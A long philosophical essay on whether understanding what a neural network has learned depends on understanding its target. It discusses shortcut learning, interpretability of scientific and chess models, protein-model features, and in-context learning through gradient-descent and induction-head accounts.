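*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of deep networks are symptoms of a single problem: the network takes a shortcut, learning a rule that works on its training data but isn't the one people wanted it to learn. The paper points to related findings in psychology, education and linguistics, and suggests that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems, including animals. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) mentions networks that classify an image by its background or texture instead of by the object in it. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow took this kind of shortcut.

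To explain what that classifier does, one needs to know about the data. It responds to snow because of where people happened to photograph wolves, which zoology would not reveal. But to recognize this as a shortcut, one also has to know that a wolf on grass is still a wolf. A shortcut is a mismatch between the data and the target, so identifying one requires knowing something about both.

Planetary orbits are a harder case. Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it predicted them very accurately. To find out whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. They gave the trained network a small amount of data on a related question, in this case the force on a planet, and examined how it extrapolated to other cases. If the network had picked up Newton's law, its answers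 should have followed

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues then had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers, and the result was a nonsensical law of force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that the failure persisted with as many as 20 billion symbols of training data, and says that its cause was still unclear.

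Whether this network took a shortcut depends on what it was for. It was trained to predict positions and did that well. Decades before Newton published his law of gravitation, Kepler described the orbits as ellipses and predicted where planets would be. The network may likewise have found a perfectly good way to predict paths, but it failed if its makers wanted it to learn mechanics. The difference matters in practice because Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on such probes also did better at learning new tasks that relied on the same underlying laws.

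Because the researchers knew Newton's law, they could tell that the network had not learned it. Knowing the law was not enough to identify what the network had learned instead, and they leave that question open. Answering it would probably require studying the training orbits closely to find which regularities are enough to predict the next position, then experimenting on the network's internals.

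The Othello network is also a reason for caution about negative results like this one. Linear probes for black and white did badly there because the researchers had described the board in terms that the network didn't use. The orbit network might likewise have encoded a quantity other than force, such as a planet's energy, from which force doesn't follow simply. The strange formula is evidence that it hadn't learned Newton's law in a readily usable form, but the network may have learned something else that is true about planets.

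An analyst who knows nothing about the target can still detect some failures, most easily memorisation. Before it grokked, the network that learned modular addition got its training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, which anyone with an answer sheet could have noticed. That test doesn't catch a shortcut that holds throughout the data, such as identifying wolves by the snow behind them, because the test photographs show wolves in snow too. The analyst could cover parts of each photograph to find out which ones the network relies on. But if she can't tell which part is the wolf, she won't know that relying on the background is a mistake.

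She could also train several networks on the same data from different starting points and search for inputs on which they disagree. If one network's answer is "wolf" and another's is "husky", she can conclude that at least one is wrong without knowing anything about wolves, though she would still need someone else to tell her which. The method finds nothing when all the networks take the same shortcut, as they probably would if they were all trained on the same snowy photographs.

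## Systems that have learned what people do not yet know

Shai and colleagues found a fractal in a transformer because they had already worked out what the fractal should look like. Other researchers checked their probes against the rules of Othello, or a network's answers against Newton's law. If the dependence claim is right, this kind of help is unavailable when a network has learned something about its target that nobody knows. People should then have trouble understanding the network, at least in that respect.

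Boge reached a similar conclusion by thinking about what-opacity. He points out that the studies that identified what a network had learned were benchmarks, meaning tests on material people already understood. The particle collisions were simulated, and laboratories had already determined the protein structures by experiment. Researchers could therefore check whether the network relied on a quantity they knew, such as the invariant mass. Scientists who use a network to discover something new may not know which quantities to check.

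How much help people have in understanding what a network has found depends on how they trained it. In supervised learning, people label the training examples, and the labels reflect some of what they know about the target. When a network helped astronomers find four new pulsars, they already knew what sort of object it had found. Other networks learn only from examples that people have labelled "background", and treat whatever doesn't fit as an anomaly. In unsupervised learning, the network has no labels and groups or compresses the data using whatever structure it detects. Such a network could find things that no theory predicts, but people would have no labels to help them identify what it had found.

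Boge expects the worst trouble when scientists are exploring without much theory, their unsupervised network predicts something unexpected, and making sense of it takes a radically new concept. Scientists have also met surprising findings and needed new concepts without networks. When physicists discovered the muon, a particle no theory had predicted, Isidor Rabi asked "Who ordered that?" Faraday's concept of magnetic lines of force took about two decades to develop fully. Boge worries that scientists would fit such a strange finding into their existing concepts and so misinterpret it, though he doesn't claim this is inevitable.

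### The Actually Smart Hans problem

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was really watching his trainer for clues. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them is a modern example. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which a network might succeed because it relies on a feature that really does hold throughout the data, but people lack the concept they would need to recognise it.

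Boge thinks that networks have functional concept proxies rather than concepts. These proxies are parts of a network that function as a concept would in some tasks but not in others. For example, Bau and colleagues found units in an image-generating network that were associated with trees, and as they switched off more of these units, the trees gradually disappeared from the images. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges. A person who knows what a bedroom is wouldn't count smudges as part of one, so Boge concludes that the network had learned which pixels go together and not what a bedroom is.

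Boge's best example of a readable proxy is SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues trained to predict the position of a swinging pendulum from its past positions. The network had to compress what it used from those positions into three numbers. After training, one number varied with the damping (how strongly friction slows the pendulum), another varied with the spring constant (which mostly sets how fast it swings), and the third hardly varied. Boge points out that this was easy to see only because the researchers knew which quantities to plot the numbers against. Iten and colleagues hope that networks will one day suggest new formulations of quantum mechanics, but in that case researchers would not know which quantities to plot.

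That may be too pessimistic. Suppose someone who had never heard of friction could set SciNet's numbers by hand and watch the predictions change. A damped swing follows

x(t) = A e^(−bt/2m) cos(ωt + φ), with ω² = k/m − (b/2m)²

Here x is the position, A and φ fix how the swing starts, b is the damping, k is the spring constant and m is the mass. If k/m is 4 and b/m is 0.4 (measuring time in seconds), each swing takes 3.16 seconds, and the swings shrink to about a third of their size every 5 seconds. Doubling the damping makes them shrink twice as fast but lengthens each swing only to 3.21 seconds. So this person could see that one number controls how quickly the motion dies away and another how quickly it repeats. If the network's predictions were accurate, the person would have learned something about the network and about pendulums at the same time. This would be harder if both of the network's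 numbers mixed damping and stiffness.

SciNet also illustrates Boge's worry about old concepts. Iten and colleagues trained it on the positions of the Sun and planets as seen from the Earth, and its internal numbers followed the planets' angles as seen from the *Sun*. Suppose an astronomer in 1500 had received such a network for Mars. If we treat the orbits as circles, one number would grow by about 0.99° a day, the Earth's motion around the Sun, and the other by 0.52° a day, the motion of Mars.

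The astronomer could have explained both while still believing that the Earth stands still. In Ptolemy's system, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth. The centre moves 0.52° a day, and the line from the centre to Mars turns 0.99° a day, the same rate as the Sun. With this reading, the astronomer could predict the network's output for any date, and what the output would be if either number were different. That is a fair amount of model understanding, and it rests on a false theory of the planets. But networks for Jupiter and Saturn would also contain 0.99°, and Ptolemy's system gives no reason why every outer planet should share the Sun's rate. Someone who knows that the Earth orbits the Sun can immediately explain why. This fits the moderate version of the dependence claim.

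Boge has another reason to take inscrutable features seriously. When researchers added noise, too faint to see, to a photograph of a panda, a network that had classified it correctly called it a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues built a set of training images in which the only useful features left were fragile ones, which small changes like this noise destroy. A network that learned from these images did very well on ordinary test images. So the fragile features carry real information about what is in a picture, although people can't see them.

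Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, compare such features to "grue", a property that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. A thing is grue if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Perhaps people find this artificial only because of how their minds evolved, and a science that used equally odd properties might predict more. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that invisible features help a network apply labels that people chose, but not that a science of nature would predict more with such features or need them.

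Boge adds that networks without real concepts couldn't explain their discoveries to anyone. His examples of muddled explanations come from language models of around 2022, so they are weak evidence about later ones. His claim holds better for a network like SciNet, which outputs only positions.

### A search for anomalies

Particle physicists have tried to build the kind of network that Boge has in mind. Quarks produced in a collision turn into cone-shaped sprays of particles called jets, which physicists can draw as images of where the energy went. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image through a narrow layer and reconstructs it. Physicists train one on jets they understand, then run it on new ones. If it reconstructs a jet badly, the jet may come from an unknown process.

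Boge and de Regt describe tests in which jets from top quarks, which physicists know well, stood in for the unknown. The autoencoder picked them out successfully, even when up to 10% of its training images were top jets. Finke and colleagues then trained an autoencoder on top jets and used it to pick out the ordinary ones, but it did worse than random choice.

Top jets have more structure than ordinary jets, so their images are harder to rebuild. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an autoencoder trained on ordinary jets has an average error of 1 on ordinary jets and 6 on top jets. If it were trained on top jets instead, the error might be 2 on ordinary jets and 4 on top jets. The top jets still have the larger error, so the autoencoder flags the jets it trained on as anomalies. In the original tests, it was probably detecting complexity, and the anomalies happened to be complex.

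Finke and colleagues tried to fix this by smearing out bright pixels, without much success. Fraser and colleagues tried different ways of training the autoencoder and measuring its errors, and found that the best choice depended on which anomaly they were looking for. They concluded that "one cannot optimize without a signal model in mind", where a signal model is a theory of what the anomaly looks like. Boge and de Regt see a trade-off between making a method robust and relying on little theory. Physicists can make the method more robust by designing it around a rough idea of what they want to find. They could run many autoencoders, each suited to a different theory, and would then have a good chance of understanding whatever turned up, but they would no longer be searching for something that no theory predicts.

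In this case people learned about the model first, by using a target they already understood. Nobody could have swapped the roles with a real anomaly, because nobody would have had a supply of anomalies to train on. This supports the moderate claim. However, the swap required examples of top jets more than an understanding of them. Someone with two unlabelled piles of images could have trained the model on each pile in turn and discovered the same flaw.

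### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero, including some that seem to go beyond what people know. The researchers showed four top grandmasters positions that exemplified these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp.

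Four players are too few to show how widely people could learn these concepts, and their improvement may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. Even so, the result counts against the expectation that new machine knowledge will stay out of people's reach. The researchers found the concepts in the model before the grandmasters learned them, but they still relied on knowledge of chess. To call a concept new, they needed some idea of what chess players already know, and to teach it, they needed positions that a grandmaster could make sense of.

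It is less clear what the grandmasters understood afterwards. Someone who solves a new position of the right type has handled a neighbouring case, as Hills requires. But a player can find a good move without being able to say why it is good, and Beisbart wouldn't count such a hunch as explanatory understanding. A grandmaster who can find AlphaZero's move can also predict AlphaZero, so the same skill counts as a little phenomenon understanding and a little model understanding, and the grandmasters probably gained both together.

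Chess is a favourable case because people know all its rules. They still have strategy to learn, but they can test a new idea by playing it out. A physicist with an unexplained signal has no complete list of nature's rules to test it against.

### Protein features without a label

Biologists know some of what proteins do and have recorded it in databases as annotations, for instance that a certain stretch of a protein binds to a metal. *InterPLM* (2024) looked for features inside ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences, and compared them with these annotations. The tool for finding the features was a sparse autoencoder. Unlike the physicists' autoencoder, this kind usually has a *wide* middle layer, only a few of whose units are active at once. In a common version, the calculation is

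z = max(Wa + b, 0), â = Vz + c

Here a is the list of ESM-2's activations at one position in a protein, z is a much longer list of features, â is the reconstruction of a, and W, V, b and c are the numbers that training adjusts. Training reduces the difference between â and a, but also penalises active features. If this works well, each feature responds to one recognisable kind of thing, whereas a single unit of ESM-2 may respond to several.

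Some of the features corresponded to known annotations. Suppose a feature is active on nearly all the stretches that databases list as binding zinc, and on a few others. A biologist could guess that the others bind zinc too, and that nobody has recorded it. *InterPLM* reports using features to fill in missing annotations like this. People used their partial knowledge of the target to interpret the model, and then learned a little more about the target from the model.

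Other features were coherent but matched no annotation. For these, people learned about the model first, and may so far have learned little else. They can list the proteins that activate a feature. *InterPLM* also describes using another language model to propose descriptions of features, and adjusting features to steer the protein sequences that ESM-2 generates. So a person could know what activates a feature and what changes when they increase it, and still not know what it has to do with proteins in a cell. The analyst who read off the tide program's two periods without having heard of the Moon was in much the same position.

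*InterPLM* calls these features "potentially new protein motifs", and the caution is appropriate. A feature without an annotation may not be a discovery, since databases have gaps and a specialist might recognise it at once. It could also reflect which proteins people have chosen to sequence. Experiments on the proteins might settle this, but looking further inside ESM-2 won't.

### New words for machine concepts

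When Lu and colleagues found the direction for charge in ESMFold, they already had a word for it, but people may have no words for features like the unannotated ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* describes interpretation as translating what a machine has learned into language that people can understand, and suggests that people can take in only the part of its knowledge that they can also verify. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that our language lacks the words for such a translation, and proposes introducing new ones for the concepts that machines use.

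This section's title is too strong for some of the networks that people have already analyzed, because people had the concepts to understand them but were using the wrong ones. The Othello network became easy to interpret when researchers replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". To understand the multiplication network, they only had to put familiar numbers in a different order.

Even when a new word is necessary, coining it is only a first step. Suppose biologists call one of ESM-2's unannotated features "blick", and define a stretch of protein as blick if it activates that feature. They can then discuss and count blick stretches, but the word still describes only the network. It describes proteins once someone can pick out blick stretches without running ESM-2, or can say what they have in common chemically. The grandmasters passed a similar test by solving the positions themselves.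 They learned to do this by studying examples, without new words, so vocabulary may matter less than the title suggests.

Boge and de Regt discuss a more demanding test of whether understanding has passed from a machine to a person. In a proposal by Krenn and colleagues, a human or AI teacher explains a scientific theory to a human student. A referee then questions teacher and student separately, and if the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher counts as having understood. Barman and colleagues suggest grading understanding by asking what the phenomenon is like, why it happens, and what would happen if something were different. For blick proteins, a biologist could so far answer a few "what" questions. The grandmasters could answer some "what if" questions, since they could choose moves in new positions, but perhaps not many "why" questions.

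### Keeping control without full understanding

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) asks how far scientists can stay in charge of research that depends on such systems. He says scientists have epistemic control over a tool to the extent that it meets two conditions. The *tracking* condition is that the tool responds to the standards the scientists accept. The *tracing* condition is that at least one scientist can follow how it reached its result. A biologist who copies DNA in a laboratory has plenty of control, because they can check each step against current standards and explain how the final sample came about.

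Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity this literature uses, thinks learning systems threaten this control. As Ratti presents his view, a network builds its own features, and these may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field. A psychiatrist can help choose features, such as the thickness of the cortex, for a network that reads brain scans, and can then say what each feature measures. But if the network makes its own features from the pixels, one feature may be spread over many units, and each unit may contribute to many features. The psychiatrist then can't tell whether the features have anything to do with psychiatry.

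Ratti accepts much of this but thinks it matters only for some goals. In cancer research, biologists want to explain tumours by mechanisms, and nobody can turn a large network's features into a well-organised mechanism. But biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular types, and they can check a network's sorting against clinical and laboratory measurements without interpreting its features. People also decide which data to use and how to score the result, including whether missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm.

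This is a convincing account of how research can continue, but the check can fail when the network has learned something its users do not yet know. A real type of tumour that no current measurement reflects would look like a mistake, and doctors might recognise it only later, when the patients responded differently to treatment. Ratti himself notes a subtler risk, that biologists who adopt these tools may drift towards questions about sorting, because the tools are good at sorting and poor at explaining mechanisms. Biologists would then keep control of their tools partly by giving up on the kind of understanding they used to want.

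### Did the model or the target come first?

A defender of the dependence claim can argue that these cases confirm it. Researchers could read SciNet's numbers easily because they knew about pendulums, and the unannotated protein features remain obscure as long as their biology does. An opponent can argue that the cases refute the claim, because Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero's internals before people learned the new chess.

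The opponent's argument doesn't work as it stands, because the dependence claim doesn't restrict where research can start. Geologists can start drilling before they understand the rock. To refute the claim, the opponent needs a case in which people understood what a system had learned but not the corresponding part of the target. The unannotated features come closest, since people can list what activates them and change the network's output by adjusting them. But this counts only against the strongest form of the claim, not the moderate one, because a biologist who learned what the features did in a cell would presumably understand them better.

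The defender's argument could also make the claim impossible to refute. If someone deciphers a feature and thereby learns something new about proteins, the defender says that the feature became clear only as the target did, and if someone fails to decipher it, the defender blames ignorance of the target. The chess case shows how easily this happens, because learning what AlphaZero has discovered about chess is itself learning something about chess, so the first could hardly have occurred without the second.

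The moderate claim does make a testable prediction, though. Researchers could take two sets of features from ESM-2, one annotated and one not, that are equally active and equally important to the network's output. They could show biologists some of the proteins that activate each feature, then ask them to predict which new proteins will activate it and how the output will change if someone increases its activation. If the claim is right, the biologists should do better on the annotated features. If they do equally well on both, knowing the biology adds less to understanding the network than the claim implies. Unannotated features may also be harder for reasons unrelated to human ignorance, such as being more complicated. To control for that, the researchers could hide the annotations from half of the biologists and choose features that these biologists wouldn't recognise.

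## Learning that happens while the system is in use

ESM-2's weights are fixed, so its features don't change while biologists study them. Other systems keep learning after training ends. For example, a language model that has never seen a company's invoice codes can often use them correctly after a few examples, but may lose that ability by the next conversation. If understanding a system means understanding what it has learned, people may have to study the model again in every conversation.

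### Where the system keeps what it learns

In *in-context learning*, a model learns from information in its input while its weights stay fixed and only its activations change. For example, if someone types three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model supplies the French. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues remark in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that in some sense this is just what a model of text is designed to do, since it uses earlier words to predict later ones. They measure in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th and 50th tokens of a text (a token is a word or part of one). Every chat assistant built on a language model relies on this ability.

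Many commercial assistants also keep *stored notes*. An assistant might record that a user is vegetarian, and weeks later a program puts the note back into the model's input. The note has no effect until then, so this amounts to in-context learning with a longer memory.

A system can also update its weights during use. Some recommendation systems do this, as do some spam filters when people mark messages as junk. Makers of large language models usually keep a model's weights fixed until they release a new version, and models that change their own weights during a conversation are mostly a subject of research.

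*Training in an open environment* is defined by where the data come from, so it overlaps with the other kinds. Facchini and Termine's examples are the web and whatever part of the world a robot or self-driving car interacts with. Language models routinely train on web pages before release, and their weights then stay fixed. A household robot that kept adjusting its weights as it moved around would be learning in an open environment while in use, but such robots are still largely experimental.

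### Why the argument looks stronger here

Suppose a company sells the tide program to fifty harbours, and each copy fits its seven numbers after installation. An inspector at the factory can read all the code but can't find any periods in it, because the program hasn't fitted them yet. A year later, each copy has its own set of numbers, and one set may reflect the habits of a lock keeper. The inspector could fully understand how the program fits its waves without knowing what any copy has learned.

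Similarly, a language model's makers can study the weights before release, but they can't study what the model picks up from a user's examples until the user types them. Olsson and colleagues note that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long context. In Boge's terms, the makers might reduce how-opacity in advance, but they can't yet reduce what-opacity about the user's examples.

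The model also learns different things from different users, such as exchange rates from one and pigeon breeding records from another. The argument from function requires people to grasp what a system has learned about its target, but there now seem to be as many targets as users, and nobody understands all of them.

A critic could use this to argue against the dependence claim. If understanding a chat assistant required understanding everything its users might bring up, nobody could understand one, however much researchers learned about its internals. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to distinguish what the assistant is for from what its state in a particular conversation is for.

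### The chameleon and the leaf

Millikan's theory of functions already makes such a separation. Her best-known example, which she revisits in *Biofunctions* (Millikan, 2002), is the mechanism that rearranges the pigments in a chameleon's skin. On the usual account, natural selection kept this mechanism because it made the skin match the background. Its proper function is *relational* because its job is to produce a match rather than any particular colour. When the chameleon sits on a green leaf, the mechanism has the *adapted* proper function of turning the skin green, and it loses this function when the animal moves to a brown branch.

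The pattern on the skin may be one that no chameleon has ever had before. It therefore can't owe its function to earlier copies that did the same job. Millikan says it has a *derived* proper function, which it gets from the mechanism that produced it. As Roloff defines the term, a product's derived functions are the further functions that its producer performs by making the product. The mechanism hides the animal from predators by colouring its skin, so this green pattern has the function of hiding the animal on this leaf. (Roloff notes that the colours may also serve as signals to other chameleons.)

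The mechanism's function is to match the animal's skin to whatever background it is on, so each pattern it produces has the function of matching a particular background. If the mechanism works badly and produces brown skin on a green leaf, the brown skin still has the function of hiding the animal there, even though it fails to do so. Millikan considers it important that things with derived functions sometimes can't perform them, because whatever produces them sometimes works under abnormal conditions.

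Some philosophers find derived functions an artificial addition to the theory. Justin Garson, for instance, objects that Millikan first denies functions to things without the right ancestors and then uses a separate distinction to give them functions "of a lesser rank". Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing to the theory, because someone who says that this pattern is for hiding the animal on this leaf is just describing the mechanism's relational function and mentioning the leaf.

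To apply this to a language model, we need a reason to think its learning mechanism has a function. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is a form of artificial selection, and that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. The comparison with evolution is loose, because training usually adjusts one set of weights rather than breeding from the best of several. But the model's makers also intend it to pick up tasks from examples, and on most accounts such an intention is enough to give an artefact a function.

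The trained network then corresponds to the pigment mechanism, and its function is to fit whatever examples it receives. Its activations after reading one user's examples correspond to the pattern on the skin, and their derived function is to predict that user's target. No engineer designed these momentary activations and training didn't select them, but they can still be right or wrong about exchange rates.

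The defender can therefore answer the critic that understanding the learner requires understanding the relation it is supposed to produce between its state and its examples. Only someone who wants to understand a particular state needs to know about exchange rates or pigeons.

### One step of learning inside a layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, describe a learner simple enough to show the difference in numbers. Suppose the input contains N examples, each a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), followed by a new x whose y the network has to predict. One way to learn from the examples is to assume that y = wx and look for a good value of w. The loss, which is the average squared error divided by 2, is

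L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

w = (η/N) Σ xᵢyᵢ

The prediction for the new x is therefore

wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

An attention layer can calculate the right-hand side directly. It compares the new item with each earlier one, which gives a number for how well they match, and then adds up a contribution from each earlier item in proportion to its match. Here the match is xᵢx and the contribution is yᵢ. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one can choose the weights of a *linear* attention layer so that it carries out exactly this step. (Ordinary attention includes a further operation, softmax, which turns the matches into positive shares that add up to 1.)

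Let the step size be 0.4. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a new x of 3, the matches are 3 and 6, and the layer outputs 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. The same weights give all the predictions in this table:

| Examples | Rule behind them | w after one step | Prediction at x = 3 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | y = 2x | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, −1), (2, −2) | y = −x | −1 | −3 | −3 |
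| (1, 1), (2, 4) | y = x² | 1.8 | 5.4 | 9 |

The layer computes its prediction directly from the examples and the new x without storing w, although anyone can recover w by reading the prediction at x = 1. A person who knows the formula can work out every prediction on paper, including what the layer would output if one of the examples were different. That person understands the layer well by Hills's standard, and doesn't need to know what x and y stand for.

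This person can also foresee some errors. Given the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), which also follow y = 2x, the layer arrives at w = 8 and predicts 48 for x = 6, when the right answer is 12. A step size that suits small inputs overshoots on larger ones. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the layers they trained also did worse on inputs outside the training range, as did gradient descent.

The error in the last row of the table is different, because predicting it requires knowing what the examples describe. With w = 1.8, the layer gives 1.8 and 3.6 for the examples themselves, where the answers were 1 and 4, so a careful person would notice that something is wrong. But the examples could be rough measurements of a quantity proportional to x, in which case 5.4 is a sensible guess. Or they could lie on the line y = 3x − 2, which would make the answer 7. In fact they are the areas of square tiles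 with sides of 1 and 2, so the correct answer is 9 and the layer falls short by 3.6.

Sometimes the examples don't even contain a warning. If tickets cost £2 each, one costs £2, two cost £4 and three cost £6. If a colony starts with one cell and doubles every hour, it has 2 cells after one hour, 4 after two and 8 after three. The first row of the table fits the tickets and the cells equally well. The layer would have the same activations in both cases and would output 6, which is right for the tickets and wrong for the cells. Even the most thorough inspection of the layer therefore couldn't show whether 6 was the right answer.

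### Whether trained networks do this

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a linear attention layer on a constant supply of new problems, most of them with ten inputs and ten examples. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent. After a simple correction for scale, its weights also matched those in the proof so closely that averaging the two sets of weights worked just as well. The match in weights is much stronger evidence than the match in predictions, because the two staircase networks would also have passed a test of predictions alone.

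Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. When the researchers supplied each x and its y as separate items, a two-layer network seemed to copy each pair into one item in its first layer and carry out one gradient step in its second. Von Oswald and colleagues say their findings are restricted to small transformers and simple problems of this kind, and they expect the mechanism to explain only part of in-context learning.

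Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues studied the same question in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), using transformers of up to 16 layers. They proved that transformers can carry out gradient descent and ridge regression, which favours small values of w to reduce overfitting to noisy examples. But in their tests without noise, the trained networks' predictions agreed most closely with those of ordinary least squares, which directly computes the w that best fits the examples.

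The table above couldn't have distinguished these possibilities. With x values of 1 and 2, a step size of 0.4 happens to reach the best w in one step, so ordinary least squares gives the same three predictions. For (2, 4) and (4, 8), least squares gives the correct 12, while the single step gives 48. Akyürek and colleagues compared methods on many problems where they disagree, and found that the method a network most resembled changed with its depth and with the noise in its data. They also report preliminary evidence that a network's later layers encode w. But comparing predictions only identifies which function of the examples a network computes, not how the network computes it.

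Softmax also makes it harder to extend these results to ordinary language models. In the ticket example, softmax would turn the matches 3 and 6 into shares of about 5% and 95%. With the same contributions, 2 and 4, the layer would then output 3.9, and no shares could raise the output above 4. A real transformer can rescale this output or add layers. Von Oswald and colleagues still found some agreement with gradient descent when they used softmax, though less than without it.

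*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticises the gradient-descent account for relying on linear attention, linear problems and inputs that already combine each x with its y. It offers a replacement in which the output of a softmax attention layer equals the prediction of a different model that first transforms its inputs and then learns by gradient descent. So the dispute is partly about which learning procedure the attention layer is equivalent to, and no one in it needs to know what the numbers measure.

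### Copying a pattern forward

Research on language models has concentrated on a different mechanism, the *induction head*. This is an attention head (one of the units that carry out attention within a layer) that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". In the small models that Olsson and colleagues could analyse fully, this takes two heads in different layers. One attaches to each token a record of the token before it, and the other uses these records to find the token that followed the earlier occurrence.

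The rule that induction heads follow works for any tokens, so it isn't a memorised table of common phrases. Olsson and colleagues define these heads by how they behave on repeated random sequences of tokens, which have no structure to learn except the repetition.

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same period. When they altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers consider this strong causal evidence for small models that consist only of attention layers. For large models, their evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning was mainly correlational,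 and they warn that something else could explain the correlations.

Later work has extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the effect of switching off all the induction heads in three language models that had to learn patterns in artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

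This confirms that the heads are necessary for that task in those models, but it doesn't confirm the larger hypothesis, because even the largest of the three models is small by 2026 standards and the sequences were artificial. The 3-billion-parameter model's remaining ability also suggests that some in-context learning doesn't use the heads the researchers removed.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explain how training produces an induction head. They used a modified transformer and a minimal task, and proved that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions. In their experiments, three of these directions accounted for the head's appearance. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long. This is a rare case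 in which people can predict roughly how training will go, and the task used has no subject matter.

Ordinary text is less convenient because the same token can have several continuations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure* gives the examples of "San" and "New". Suppose a letter mentions New York in its first paragraph and the writer's move to New Orleans in its last. Someone who understands induction heads can predict that such a head will make "York" more likely after the second "New", but they have to know where the writer is moving to predict that this is a mistake.

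### Is it enough to understand the learner?

These results support an obvious reply to the argument that learning during use strengthens the dependence claim. The reply is that people who understand the general learner don't need to understand each thing it learns. Muşat and colleagues didn't need a subject matter, and the formula for the attention layer applies to both tickets and tiles.

Millikan's own principles support this reply. An adding machine may return 237 one day and 257,000 the next, but it adds both times. Millikan's "descriptive generality requirement" is that we should describe a function in the most general terms that explain how the thing performs it. A good account of digestion covers fats and sugars, but doesn't need to discuss navel oranges separately. (She makes an exception for an adding machine that looks up every sum in a huge table, because no general principle explains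 its answers.) By this standard, someone who explains how the layer fits a line to any examples has explained how it works, and doesn't need to include the details of tickets.

But a general learner isn't equally suited to every target. Von Oswald and colleagues enabled their network to learn curves by adding units that transformed the inputs before they reached the attention layer. Suppose these units turned x into x². With a suitable step size (2/17), the network would get the area of the third tile exactly right, but it would price three tickets at about £9.50 instead of £6. A designer can't remove this trade-off by understanding attention better, because which transformation is useful depends on whether users are more likely to ask about tiles or tickets. Akyürek and colleagues' findings about noise are similar, since how much a learner should trust its examples depends on how reliable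 such examples usually are. Explaining why a learner generally succeeds therefore requires knowing something about what its targets have in common.

The reply also seems to work better for narrow learners than for broad ones. A honeybee dances to show other bees where to find nectar. Garson grants that Millikan's theory can explain how a new dance indicates a new place, but doubts that this kind of explanation extends to thoughts about communism. Roloff answers that the dance is a very limited system, and that a mechanism for forming concepts could have the far more flexible function of producing a concept of whatever the person has just encountered.

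The attention layer is like the dance. Someone who knows its general formula needs only one number, w, to know its state. A language model is more like the mechanism for forming concepts. Someone who knows that it continues patterns from its context still knows almost nothing about its state after it has read fifty pages of a lawsuit. They could follow how the model uses those pages much better if they understood the case. Similarly, the fractal in the transformer trained on Mess3 was a map of momentary states, and researchers could predict it only because they knew the process behind the data.

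Understanding the learner is enough to answer the critic who found the dependence claim absurd, but knowledge of the target can still be necessary. A zoologist can understand how chameleons change colour without having seen the particular leaf a chameleon is sitting on. But if a hawk catches that chameleon, the zoologist has to look at the leaf to find out whether the skin failed to match it.

### Users who supplied the data

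Another reply is that the missing knowledge is often easy to find, because the person who supplied the examples knows the target best. A tiler who types in the areas of two tiles will see at once that 5.4 is wrong for the third. The tiler doesn't need to know about attention layers to spot this error, and the people who built the layer couldn't have spotted it. This case fits Facchini and Termine's view that opacity depends on a person's background and purposes, since the network's answers may puzzle the tiler less than they puzzle its makers.

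This is reassuring about how people use such systems, but it doesn't count against the dependence claim. The tiler can tell that 5.4 is wrong but not why the network gave that answer, while the builder can explain how the network got it but doesn't know what is wrong with it. Each lacks half of the explanation, as we would expect if the moderate version of the claim were true.

Someone can also supply data without understanding it. A laboratory assistant could type in the cell counts without knowing that the cells double every hour. People often give a system examples because they can't state the rule. Someone who wants a letter in the style of their late grandfather may be able to supply twenty of his letters, and recognise a poor imitation, without being able to describe the style.

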